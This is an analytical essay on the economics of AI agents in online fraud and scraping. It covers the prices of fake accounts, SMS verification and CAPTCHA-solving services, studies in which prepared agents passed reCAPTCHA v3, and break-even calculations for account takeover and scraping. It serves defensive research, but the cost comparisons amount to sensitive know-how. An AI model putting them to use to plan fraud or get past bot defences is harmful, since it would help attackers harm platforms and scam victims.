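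The lack of a market for criminal agents is weaker evidence than it seems that agents are of little use to criminals. When forum users asked for bots that could browse like humans, others told them to use the agents that legitimate companies sell. Nobody can charge much for a criminal version of something that an ordinary subscription provides, so the market may be missing because the mainstream product is good enough. Hughes and colleagues also interpret a decline in threads about AI-written articles as a sign of success, reasoning that people stop asking for advice once a method works. By that reasoning, a lack of discussion about other uses could also mean either that the method works or that people have lost interest. Their case against Dark AI is stronger because it relies on bad reviews as well as fading interest.

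The kind of trade they expected was becoming visible. Dupont and colleagues found a seller advertising an AI caller for bank and cryptocurrency scams in May 2025. EvilTokens and ATHR, the phishing and phone-fraud platforms with AI built in, later offered similar services to anyone who could pay. This suggests a mixture of the effects in the table, in which skilled people use AI to build better products and beginners rent them.

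### What this says about newcomers

Reports from forum researchers and from AI developers can both be accurate. Suppose that 1,000 beginners try a scheme with AI and ten succeed. A developer investigating abuse will find the ten, while forum researchers will mostly hear from the 990 who failed. AI's effect depends on how many of the same 1,000 would have succeeded with a rented kit. If ten would have, AI added no successful entrants, and if two would have, AI increased the number fivefold. Neither body of evidence includes this comparison.

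Until the end of 2025, most beginners on the forums gained little from AI programming tools, largely because they could already buy or copy what they needed. A few people with little skill did make things they probably couldn't have made alone, and by 2026 agents were doing more of the technical work for such people. The skill requirement has therefore probably fallen for some tasks, especially writing in a foreign language and programming. It has probably fallen less for a whole commodity scheme, because a newcomer must still find working accounts or stolen logins, keep platforms from shutting the operation down, and turn the proceeds into money.

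AI might also bring in newcomers who are already skilled. From mid-2025, Hughes and colleagues saw growing anxiety on the forums about programming jobs, and they suggest that layoffs could push capable developers towards fraud. These developers would need no technical help, so comparing beginners with and without an agent would miss them.

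## Access cost: creating, taking over and using accounts

A laid-off programmer who turns to fraud may need no help with the software, but still needs accounts to run it from. Access cost, which covers everything an attempt needs before it can start, has five parts:

- the account itself, which an attacker can register, buy from a bulk seller or take over from its owner
- phone verification, in which a website texts a code to a number and the new user types it in
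- internet addresses, because websites slow down or block an address that registers many accounts
- CAPTCHAs and other checks that try to detect automated visitors
- identity checks, in which a service asks for a photo ID or similar proof

Attackers could buy most of these accounts ready-made long before AI agents could use a browser, so an agent cuts the cost only if it can supply them for less than the market price, which is often a few cents.

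### What each part costs

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The accounts cost between 1 and 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents. Individual sellers' prices barely changed, and sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day.

Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more than accounts without one, or about $47 per thousand instead of $30. Phone checks raised advertised prices much more. Twitter didn't require them, but some of the same sellers advertised phone-verified Facebook accounts at 45 cents to $1.50 each, and unverified ones at 10 cents. Thomas and colleagues had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they couldn't test whether the Facebook offers were genuine. Sellers included the cost of internet addresses in the account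 price. The researchers estimated that the seller with the most addresses controlled about 22,000 on a single day.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index collects daily prices from vendors that sell text-message verifications. The University of Cambridge announced it in December 2025 in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The research paper behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in the UK, 26 cents in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high Australian and Japanese prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Prices also vary by platform, from a global average of 8 cents for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

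A solved CAPTCHA costs far less. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) studied businesses that pay people to solve them. In 2007, job advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per 1,000 solutions. By 2010, after the work moved to countries with lower wages, some workers earned only 50 cents per 1,000, and customers paid as little as $1. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found seven services charging between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000.

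At those prices a CAPTCHA can't keep a determined attacker out, and Motoyama and colleagues argued that it should be judged by how much it adds to the attacker's costs. They used the Storm study's figure for a pharmacy spammer's earnings, about a thousandth of a cent per message. At a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA, the spammer has to send about 100 messages from a new webmail account to recover the cost of registering it. If the email provider shuts the account down sooner, the spammer loses money on it.

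### Accounts that fail or don't last

List prices don't include the cost of failed verifications. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. If both charged the US average of 26 cents and gave no refunds, a successful verification would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second.

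Platforms can sharply raise the failure rate. After their study, Thomas and colleagues worked with Twitter to disable 95% of the fraudulent accounts they had traced to the 27 sellers, including unsold stock. Sellers didn't raise their prices noticeably, but 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards were already suspended on delivery. At 4 cents an account, buyers then paid 40 cents for each working one. Eight of the 27 sellers also tried to sell the researchers duplicates, and 6% of the accounts were later resold to someone else.

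How long a working account lasts matters just as much. In test purchases by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, platforms removed on average just over half of more than 30,000 fake accounts. But those accounts had already delivered the fake engagement the researchers had paid for, so removing them only prevented their future use.

The earlier table of scam conversations assumed $1 for accounts and phone numbers plus 20 cents for the agent, and the sceptical group was profitable only if a conversation cost less than 50 cents. A WhatsApp verification at $1.02 fits the $1 assumption if each account lasts for one conversation. If it lasts for four, access costs about 26 cents per conversation and the total is 46 cents, so the sceptical group becomes profitable. At Japan's average price of $4.93, an account would have to last for 17 conversations for that group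 to be profitable.

Rules that make SIM cards harder to get could undo part of what scammers save by using agents. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards for verifying accounts. National rules probably work best for messaging apps that show a user's phone number, and so its country. On Facebook, a scammer can register an account in a country where verification is cheap and use it anywhere.

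### One-time costs and charges on every attempt

Some access costs recur with every attempt, like a CAPTCHA fee. Others are fixed, like the cost of writing software. When n attempts share a setup cost S and each costs a further c,

average cost per attempt = S/n + c

Setup makes up most of the cost per attempt when n is small, but S/n approaches zero as n grows, leaving only c. A defence that adds a cost to every attempt therefore limits large-scale abuse better than one that adds a cost only once, unless the defender can keep n small.

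Motoyama and colleagues compared costs to explain why people, not software, solved most CAPTCHAs in 2010. If a program that solves one kind of CAPTCHA costs $10,000 to write and hired workers cost 50 cents per 1,000 solutions, the program must produce 20 million correct answers to become cheaper. At 30% accuracy, that takes more than 65 million tries. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before that. The operator of one solving service, who had tried writing software, called it "a big waste of time".

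Ousat and colleagues found that this economic protection is weakening. They built seven test pages, put a widely used bot defence on each, and paid the seven commercial services to get past them. Each service made 100 attempts on every page it claimed to support. Every attempt at the standard puzzle checks passed. Puzzle attempts failed only on a deliberately hard set, which two services offered to solve, and one of those two succeeded 58% of the time.

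The services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, a Google product that shows no puzzle. It scores the whole visit between 0 and 1, and the website decides what to do with low scores. The seven services passed 23% of the time on average. Three never passed, and the best passed 63% of the time. This kind of defence is common. Of the 35,786 sites where the researchers detected one of four major products, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3.

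Most unmodified AI agents also failed against it, and Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, declined to fill in the login forms at all. After a one-time preparation, however, agents could pass the check. Ousat and colleagues combined two agent programs with four language models and had each pair attempt 100 logins. The pairs completed between 55% and 99% of their attempts, and every completed login passed the check. The other attempts failed because the agent didn't finish the form. Once the attacker has made the preparation, the defence adds nothing measurable to c, so its whole cost is in S.

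The weak points of this result are S and n. The researchers already had what the preparation required, so they put no price on it, and they made their 800 attempts on their own test pages. On a real website, other controls might detect one setup logging in to thousands of accounts and block it. Ousat and colleagues argue that demanding a higher score won't work, because the prepared agents scored 0.9 to 1.0, as high as genuine users. This differs from 2010, when a website could defeat a program by changing its puzzles, with little inconvenience to its visitors. The researchers recommend tying a good score to a device that an attacker can't copy or move. An attacker would then have to pay S again for every device, which would keep n small.

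### What a login costs with an agent

An agent can also raise the cost of a step that software already does cheaply. In the 800 test logins, agents used an average of 6,390 to 77,416 tokens per login, depending on the agent program and the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, two current small models, cost 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written, according to Simon Willison. GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model, costs ten times as much, according to *Model prices* (2026). Ousat and colleagues don't report how many tokens were read versus written, so the costs in the table are based on the assumption that the agent writes one token in 20.

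| Average tokens per login | Logins completed | Cost per 1,000 completed logins, small model | Same, mid-priced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,390 | 97% | $0.79 | $7.90 |
| 30,984 | 98% | $3.79 | $37.94 |
| 77,416 | 99% | $9.38 | $93.84 |

The researchers used older models, so a current model might need more or fewer tokens. A script that fills in the same form costs almost nothing to run, or between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 logins with a bought CAPTCHA solution. If the CAPTCHA is an ordinary puzzle, the script would usually be cheaper than the agent. The agent might have to buy the solution too, because agents without a dedicated solving tool often found the puzzle but failed to solve it.

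This matters most for account takeover, where attackers try huge numbers of stolen passwords. *How cybercriminals bypass CAPTCHA*, from F5, a company that sells defences against bots, gives an example in which testing a million stolen logins requires about $1,000 of solved CAPTCHAs. If 1.5% of the passwords still work, as F5 assumes, the attacker gets 15,000 accounts at about 7 cents each. Using the agent in the middle row for every attempt, at small-model prices, would add about $3,700 and raise the cost to 31 cents an account, without yielding any more accounts.

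Attackers automated this step years ago. Ousat and colleagues cite the security company Kasada's analysis of 22 groups that specialise in it. In 65% of the attacks, the groups used paid CAPTCHA solving and rented household internet addresses. For most of these groups, an agent would replace a cheap script, so any benefit would more likely come from the less predictable work after a successful login.

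An agent can be cheaper than a solving service when a website scores the whole session. If a service charges $3 per 1,000 attempts and passes 23% of the time, the average rate, each successful login costs 1.3 cents. The next table compares that with the cost of using the agent in the middle row, at small-model prices, after $50 of preparation (an invented figure).

| Logins from one preparation | Preparation cost per login | Total per login with an agent | Total per login with a paid solving service |
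|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $1.25 | $1.25 | 1.3 cents |
| 1,000 | 5 cents | 5.4 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 10,000 | 0.5 cents | 0.9 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 100,000 | 0.05 cents | 0.4 cents | 1.3 cents |

The agent becomes cheaper than the solving service after about 5,400 logins, but it costs nearly 100 times as much if the website blocks the setup after 40. The attacker's saving therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly defenders notice reuse, which the experiment didn't test. At the best service's success rate of 63%, a successful login costs about half a cent, and the agent becomes cheaper only after about 51,000 logins.

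### Hiring people and renting phones

Agents can't do everything that access requires. For instance, they have no face to show for an identity check. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied a website, launched in February 2026, where AI agents can hire people. They collected all 303 job offers publicly visible on one day, and each independently judged which offers involved abuse.

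Software had posted 99 of the offers (32.7%) through channels meant for programs, and this share fell to 24.3% after the first days. A person can use the same channels, so their use doesn't show that an agent acted on its own. Some of the posting does look automatic, since one account published 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds.

The offers give a rough idea of what people charge for steps that resist automation:

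- $1 to follow a social media account
- $3 to $5 to register with a cryptocurrency exchange and pass its identity check
- $12 to $15 to create an email account with a linked phone service
- $150 for a verified account on a financial platform

The median across all offers, most of them harmless, was $25 per worker. These prices are a poor deal for simple accounts. Thomas and colleagues saw phone-verified Google accounts advertised at 3 to 50 cents in 2012 and 2013, so $12 is at least 24 times as much. The prices make more sense for accounts that require a real person's identity, because bulk sellers can't produce those as easily.

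These are also asking prices, and workers had filled only about 0.8% of the 12,049 places on offer. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a job offer asked, sent proof, and was neither accepted nor paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters get the work done during the application and then disappear, in which case they pay nothing.

An agent may not save much by doing the hiring. Earlier research found that about 30% of jobs on an ordinary freelance site already involved abuse, such as creating accounts and solving CAPTCHAs. If writing and posting an offer takes a person ten minutes at $3 an hour, the agent saves 50 cents on a job that pays $12 or more. The saving would be larger for an operation that posts thousands of different small jobs. The website could also make hiring harder at little cost. Seven simple filtering rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 offers,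 with one false alarm.

A phone farm is a bank of real or rented phones that one operator controls with software to make many accounts look like separate users. Human Security, a company that sells protection against bots, estimates that $2,790 a month is enough to run one (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*). The company describes four layers: hardware, phones rented over the internet, software to control them, and AI that writes scripts and handles scam conversations.

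Most of that bill is probably fixed, so the S/n formula applies here too. Over 10,000 conversations a month, a farm adds 28 cents to each one, about as much as the agent's share of the cost in the romance-scam tests described earlier. Over 1,000, it adds $2.79, so a small operator would pay mostly for phones.

Human Security also claims that AI replaces compounds of coerced workers with a subscription, though syndicates were still building compounds in 2026. The company knows what the parts of a phone farm kit do because it bought one and took it apart, but Muncaster reports no figures on what a farm's customers earn.

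### Making automated visitors pay

A website can also try to make every attempt require resources again. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose asking automated visitors to show that a language model is involved, so that a simple script would fail and an agent would have to use some computation. A CAPTCHA designed to admit only people would turn away AI agents that act for ordinary users, which more websites now want to serve.

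In their test, the website generates a report of several hundred words and asks a question that requires understanding it. Eight language models answered 85% to 100% of 100 such questions correctly, while two simple scripts scored 4% and 21%. The models used 1,647 tokens per question on average and typically took 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The website needed about a third of a millisecond to create a question and check the answer.

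For Claude Haiku 5.5, one of these checks costs about 0.026 cents at current prices. That is about 33 times what Storm's pharmacy spam earned per message, but it would add little to the cost of a conversational scam that already spends 30 cents on each target. The proposal would therefore hurt cheap scripted abuse but have almost no effect on agent-run fraud. Xu and Li accept that a malicious agent can pass the test, just as malicious people can pass CAPTCHAs.

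They also point out that an attacker can use a model to pass one check and then continue with a script. If one check allowed 1,000 messages, its cost would fall to about 3% of Storm's revenue per message. Checking more often would keep the cost per message high, but every honest agent would pay it too. The scripts' scores are another weakness, because a script that scores 21% and can retry without limit gets through after about five attempts on average. The website would therefore have to limit retries or discard the questions that simple programs can answer.

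The cost also falls as models get cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that prices fall 13-fold a year. At that rate, a check that costs 0.026 cents now would cost about 0.002 cents in a year, unless the website made its questions longer or harder.

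## Scraping: cost per page with scripts and with agents

Scrapers often don't need an account, because many of the pages they copy are open to any visitor. Scripts made copying cheap long before AI agents existed, so an agent can save money only on the parts of the job that scripts do badly or that people still do by hand.

### Where the money goes

A scraping job has five costs. Writing the scraper and repairing it when a website changes its layout are mostly labour costs. Fetching the pages and extracting the data are computing costs. Being blocked adds both kinds of cost, because somebody has to deal with the problem and may have to buy more IP addresses or CAPTCHA solutions.

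An operator can do the work in three ways:

- A hand-written script follows fixed rules for finding each item on a page. *Co-Scraper* (2026) notes that people have to put substantial effort into designing and maintaining the rules.
- An AI-written script follows the same kind of rules, but a model writes them from a few sample pages and can rewrite them when they fail. *Web Price Extraction* (2026), a review, favours this approach because one call to the model can serve thousands of pages.
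- An agent reads every page itself, so nobody writes rules, but the operator pays for the model on each page.

The agent's cost depends on how much of the page reaches the model. Li, Qiu and colleagues collected 237 pages from 50 popular websites for *WebCloak* and found that the raw code averaged 332,079 tokens a page. Reading that much costs 3.3 cents with the small models priced in the previous section, so scraping tools cut the page down first. *Making Failure Safe* (2026) tested a model that used about 3,400 tokens a page to fill in a fixed form. *PatchScout* (2026) used about 880 tokens a page to decide which links to follow and which pages were relevant. The table again assumes that the model writes one token in 20.

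| Use of the model | Tokens per page | Cost per 1,000 pages, small model | Same, mid-priced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and sorting pages (*PatchScout*) | 880 | $0.11 | $1.06 |
| Filling in a fixed form (*Making Failure Safe*) | 3,412 | $0.41 | $4.09 |
| Browser-Use, an agent that operates a browser (Li and colleagues) | 15,053 | $1.81 | $18.06 |
| Crawl4AI, a crawler with a built-in model (Li and colleagues) | 32,518 | $3.90 | $39.02 |

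Fetching a page can cost more than any of the small-model figures. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), which describes a fact-checking system, puts the price of a commercial scraping service at 0.6 cents a page, or $6 per 1,000. According to the paper, a free program would have done the job without noticeable problems.

### The break-even volume

Let F be the cost of writing and maintaining a script, s the script's cost per page, and a the agent's cost per page. Scraping N pages costs F + sN with the script and aN with the agent. The two are equal when aN = F + sN, which gives

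N = F/(a − s)

The agent is cheaper below that volume, and the script is cheaper above it. If both fetch pages the same way, the fetching cost appears in both a and s and cancels out, so only the cost of extraction matters.

Li and colleagues provide figures for F. Five scraping experts, writing code by hand, took an average of 31.5 minutes per website. Five novices who asked a model for a script took about 1.5 minutes, or four when the page needed a browser to load it. At $20 an hour, a script costs about $10.51 to write by hand and $1.34 with four minutes of prompting. The next table uses Browser-Use's token count, which puts a at about 0.18 cents with a small model, and treats the script's extraction as free. The figure of 12 repairs is invented. Each repair costs as much as writing the script, except in the last row, where a model does each one alone for 10 cents.

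| Script | F | Break-even, small model | Break-even, mid-priced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, no repairs | $10.51 | 5,800 pages | 580 pages |
| Hand-written, 12 repairs | $137 | 76,000 pages | 7,600 pages |
| AI-written, no repairs | $1.34 | 740 pages | 74 pages |
| AI-written, 12 repairs with a person prompting | $17.41 | 9,600 pages | 960 pages |
| AI-written, 12 repairs by the model alone | $2.54 | 1,400 pages | 140 pages |

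The number of repairs matters as much as the price of the model, and it is poorly known. Chundru (2026, *Agentic Compilation*) proposes calling a model only when a script breaks, but says long-term studies are needed to establish how often that happens. If a website broke a hand-written script every week for a year, F would be $557 and the break-even about 308,000 pages.

The number of websites matters even more. If an operator wants 10,000 pages from one website, the agent costs $18, an AI-written script $1.34 and a hand-written one $10.51. If the pages come from 1,000 websites with ten pages each, the agent still costs $18, but the 1,000 scripts cost about $1,340 if a person prompts an AI to write them and $10,500 if they are written by hand. Agents are therefore cheaper for small, varied jobs, such as collecting contact details from a thousand company websites, while scripts are cheaper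 for copying one large catalogue.

Fully automatic script-writing would replace agents for much of this work. Chundru found that one model call to write reusable instructions cost between 0.2 and 9.2 cents, so 1,000 websites would cost between $2 and $92 if nobody checked the results. Some of those scripts would fail. On 80 real collection tasks in *Making Failure Safe*, instructions prepared in advance passed 50% of the time, compared with 81% for a model that read each page. An operator would probably try the script first and use an agent where it failed.

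Chundru also estimated that an agent would cost $150 to collect data from 500 profiles, compared with under 10 cents for a generated script. The estimate assumes five steps per profile and 20,000 tokens per step, or 50 million tokens in all. Reading that many tokens with one of today's small models costs $5. The script is still at least 50 times cheaper, but few operators would care much about a difference of $5.

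Labour is a small part of the cost of bulk scraping. Fetching 10 million pages from one website at 0.6 cents each costs $60,000, while writing and repairing the script by hand costs $137. Using AI for that work would save about 0.2% of the total. If fetching cost a hundredth as much, using AI would save 18%.

### Tests of language-model scrapers

The most quoted figure from *WebCloak* is a recall (the share of wanted items a scraper finds) of 88.7%. This is the average for three leading scrapers on 27 pages, which Li and colleagues chose because scrapers did especially well on them. On all 237 pages, the three averaged between 54% and 71%, depending on the scraper and the round of testing. The researchers also tried 32 variants, but on only five pages, where 27 variants found several correct image links. All the pages were offline copies, so no server could slow down or refuse the scrapers.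 The results are therefore good evidence about extraction but little evidence about blocking.

The comparison between novices and experts has a similar limit. Li and colleagues report that the novices got better results faster than the experts. But the experts had to write the code themselves, and they rated the task as much easier when they could ask a model questions. An expert who could use AI fully might be as fast as the novices, and a novice without AI could have paid a scraping service. The study, which had five people in each group, shows that non-programmers can now produce a working scraper in minutes, but it doesn't measure how much they gain over the services they could already buy.

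In *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026) imitated novices instead of recruiting them. Using simple prompts, they tried to scrape 35 websites with two kinds of AI-written script and two agents. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and Simular.ai, which operates a browser.

| Type of page | AI-written scripts | Claude | Simular.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 82–93% | 100% | 100% |
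| Complex layout | 20–80% | 57% | 100% |
| Password login | Not supported | 20% | 63% |
| Login with an emailed code | Not supported | 12% | 70% |
| CAPTCHA | Not supported | 5% | 10% |

On simple pages, the scripts finished in under two seconds and the agents took 10 to 20 seconds. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that agents have made complex scraping accessible to beginners. Their results partly support this for only one of the two agents, Simular.ai, which still needed several tries on pages with logins. The agents also only had to load a page or log in to a test account, then confirm that a known word, title or profile name appeared. Copying a whole website behind a login would give the site many more chances to detect the scraping.

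Newer models would presumably do better on all these tests, but it is harder to guess how much better they would do against a website that is actively trying to block them.

WebCloak also presents the defence it is named after. The defence scrambles the page's code differently for each visit while showing people the same page, and adds hidden text to mislead models. Recall fell to zero for all three scrapers, and stayed below 2% even when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. The operator has to pay for a repair at every visit, so F in the formula is no longer spread over many pages. Li and colleagues don't claim that the defence would stop well-funded experts.

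### What scraping costs websites

A website pays to answer every request, including unwanted ones. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, found that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's data on all web requests and puts the bots' share at 35.5% for the third quarter. Both figures can be right, because a person's browser also requests the images and other files on a page, which many bots probably skip. The security company Thales classified 53% of traffic in 2025 as automated and 40% as "bad bots" (Help Net Security, *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*).

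Agent traffic was still only a tiny percentage of the total in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). It is growing quickly, though. Human Security measured a 7,851% rise in traffic from agents that click and fill in forms, compared with 597% for scrapers. Much of the non-agent traffic comes from large companies. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify in June 2026 were for training AI models, up from 22% in spring 2025. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) attributes about half of AI bot traffic in the third quarter to Meta.

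Conroy writes in *Making AI search smarter* that Cloudflare's data suggest more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed. The bot's operator pays almost nothing for a repeat visit, and the website bears the rest of the cost.

Online shops probably see more abusive scraping. Akamai examined 6.9 billion requests to a set of shops over one week and attributed 42.1% to bots. About two-thirds of the bot requests, or roughly 27% of all requests, came from scrapers that Akamai classed as bad. Akamai, Cloudflare, Thales and Human Security all sell bot protection, and each sets its own definition of a bad bot.

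### Whether defences change scrapers' behaviour

The mildest defence is robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away from certain pages but doesn't block them. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that many AI companies' crawlers follow the file and that web agents often don't. AI page fetchers load a page when someone asks a chatbot a question, and OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply in that case. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers identified on European websites reached pages that the sites had asked them to avoid, according to data from the licensing company TollBit that PPC Land (2026) describes.

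Websites are refusing more AI bot requests outright. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) found that servers refused 5.9% of these requests in January 2026 and 13% in November, after a peak of 17.3% in October. The increase doesn't show that scrapers are giving up. Akamai says that products like its own greatly reduce high-risk bot traffic, but a scraper that disappears from one shop may have moved to another. Blocking can also hurt the website. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

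Computational puzzles make the visitor's computer do a small calculation before the page loads. Xu and Li explain that these puzzles take much more computation to solve than to check. In an invented example where a puzzle takes one second per page and processor time costs 4 cents per hour, the puzzle adds about 0.001 cents a page, or $111 for 10 million pages. That is less than 1% of an agent's model cost, though it might matter to an operator whose script earns almost nothing per page. The makers of Anubis, a widely known puzzle system, recommend in its documentation that websites combine it with stronger checks.

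A charge for each page could be much larger. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports prices starting at a tenth of a cent, or $10,000 for 10 million pages, alongside direct deals worth up to $50 million a year for the largest publishers. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) assumes a price of 2 cents for a typical article, without data on what crawlers pay. That is 11 times what the Browser-Use agent spends on a small model.

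A puzzle or a charge adds the same amount to a and to s, so it leaves the break-even volume unchanged. It gives an operator a reason to copy fewer pages but no reason to switch from agents to scripts. It affects only operators who can't get the page without paying, so the most a website can collect from an unwilling scraper is what avoiding the charge would cost that scraper, including any legal risk.

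Companies that identify themselves seem to respond to incentives. Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted in Southern's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (2026), says OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed. Cloudflare is moving away from charging per crawl and is now testing payment for use. Conroy explains that a company may crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. Payment for use depends even more on the buyer's honesty, so it offers little protection against a scraper that hides.

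### How much of the scraping is new

None of these measurements separates new abusive scraping from existing scraping done by a cheaper method. An operator who replaces a script with an agent increases agent traffic without copying more pages. A beginner who scrapes a website for the first time with an AI-written script adds to the abuse, but the visits look like those of any other script. Agent traffic can therefore overstate or understate how much abusive scraping AI has added.

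Request counts also don't show who sent the requests or how the data is used. A rise in the count could come from more operators, more frequent visits by the same operators, or better detection. A shop checking a rival's prices and a fraudster collecting phone numbers may send identical requests, but only the fraudster's requests supply data for the scams whose costs the earlier sections worked out.

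## Scale: whether cheaper attempts lead to more abuse

A cheaper list of phone numbers increases fraud only if scammers use it to contact more people. The scale of abuse is the number of attempts attackers make in a given period. Pass-through is the share of a fall in attack cost that results in more attacks or greater losses.

Suppose a scam operation spends $100,000 a month on 100,000 attempts, and agents cut the cost of an attempt from $1 to 20 cents. The same budget would now pay for 500,000 attempts. If the operation makes 400,000, it has made 300,000 of the 400,000 extra attempts it could afford, so pass-through to attacks is 75%. The owners keep the remaining $20,000. Losses may rise much less, because the extra targets are harder to persuade. If losses rise from $300,000 to $480,000, the increase is $180,000, compared with $1.2 million if losses had risen fivefold, so pass-through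 to losses is 15%. Pass-through can exceed 100% if the scheme becomes so profitable that the owners increase the budget.

### Why cheaper attempts could mean more abuse

Lower costs make it profitable for scammers to approach people who have little money to lose. Suppose 1% of conversations succeed, and each conversation costs $2 with a human scammer and 30 cents with an agent. To break even, the scam must take an average of $200 from each victim with a human scammer, but only $30 with an agent.

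| Targets | Average takings per conversation | Profit with human scammers | Profit with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with $2,000 to lose | $20 | $18,000 | $19,700 |
| 50,000 people with $100 to lose | $1 | −$50,000 | $35,000 |

Human scammers would contact only the richer group and find 10 victims, who lose $20,000 in total. Agents would contact everyone and find 510 victims, who lose $70,000. The number of victims would rise 51-fold and the losses 3.5-fold, so the size of the increase depends heavily on which one is measured.

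*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that an attacker who spends effort on each target needs wealth to be visible and concentrated in a few people. At $2 a conversation, the attacker in the table needs more than $200 from each victim. At 30 cents, $30 is enough, so the attacker has little need to find rich targets.

Agents could also extend abuse to new languages and regions. Hughes and colleagues expected better translation to widen the pool of victims, workers and customers, because shared language has largely determined who trades with whom in cybercrime. But a scammer who can write to people in a new country still needs a way to collect money there.

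Cheaper attempts might also bring in new attackers. The forum evidence gives little sign that AI turned beginners into successful offenders before 2026, but lack of money keeps people out as well as lack of skill. According to a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, criminals can't raise venture capital and have to fund growth from profits. Someone with a few thousand dollars can't staff a call centre but could pay for AI agents by the conversation. Small operations that are short of cash can use what they save on labour to expand, so pass-through may be highest among them.

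### Attacks that don't pay on average

Many possible attacks never happen because they would lose money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm each year even though many are careless about security. The common assumption that a system is only as safe as its weakest point is sensible against an attacker who will try everything on one target, but an attacker who goes after millions of people needs a method that is profitable on average. For example, a dog's name might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

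Suppose, using invented prices, that each name costs $1 to find, and one name in 10,000 opens an account from which the attacker keeps $500. A million names would cost $1 million and bring in $50,000. If an agent could find names for 2 cents each, a million would cost $20,000, and the attacker would make $30,000.

The argument therefore explains well why such attacks have been rare, but it offers little reassurance about agents, because they lower the cost it relies on. Herley argues elsewhere that attackers need either costs that scale well or an efficient way to find viable targets, and cheap automated research might provide the second. The result also depends on how much the attacker can take after getting in. If the attacker could empty only 20 of the 100 accounts, they would take $10,000 and lose money on the attack even with the agent.

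### A shared pool of victims

Profitable attacks can also crowd each other out. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in open waters. Phishers draw on a limited pool of money that refills slowly, and each theft can shrink the pool by more than the amount stolen, because victims become more careful with the rest. No phisher can keep others out, so people keep joining and existing phishers do more of it as long as it pays better than their other work options. This continues until the average takings per unit of effort fall to the cost of that effort.

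Total takings rise with effort at first, then fall as phishers deplete the pool. In the invented example in the next table, average takings per attempt start at $1 and fall by a cent for every million attempts.

| Cost per attempt | Attempts once takings have fallen to cost | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 20 million | $16 million |
| 50 cents | 50 million | $25 million |
| 20 cents | 80 million | $16 million |
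| 5 cents | 95 million | $4.75 million |

Herley and Florêncio thought phishing was already past the point where more attempts increase the total stolen, so making it easier would produce more emails and less theft. They estimated that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year, roughly a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure. The $61 million comes to about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that other researchers had counted in one underground market. Herley and Florêncio warned that their estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

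They also recognised an exception, in which attempts are so expensive that costs would exceed takings even at the peak, so attackers stop before they reach it. The 80-cent row shows this, and scams that need long conversations with human workers may be in a similar position. Cutting the cost of an attempt from 80 to 50 cents raises attempts by 150% and the amount stolen by 56%. The theory can therefore predict that agents will reduce losses from mass phishing but, at least until costs fall much further, increase losses from romance scams.

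Agents don't change the premise that anyone can enter, but they may well change how much money there is to take. If an agent can persuade people who ignore mass emails, scammers can take more at every level of effort, and losses could rise past the old peak.

The theory describes a long-run outcome that takes time to reach. Herley and Florêncio cite English privateers, whose unusually high profits from raiding Spanish and French ships lasted about four years before competition removed them. If agents keep getting cheaper, the attackers who adopt each improvement first could keep earning extra money for a long time. Herley and Florêncio expected losses to fall as technology improved. However, reported fraud losses in the US rose from $12 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, though those totals cover many frauds besides phishing.

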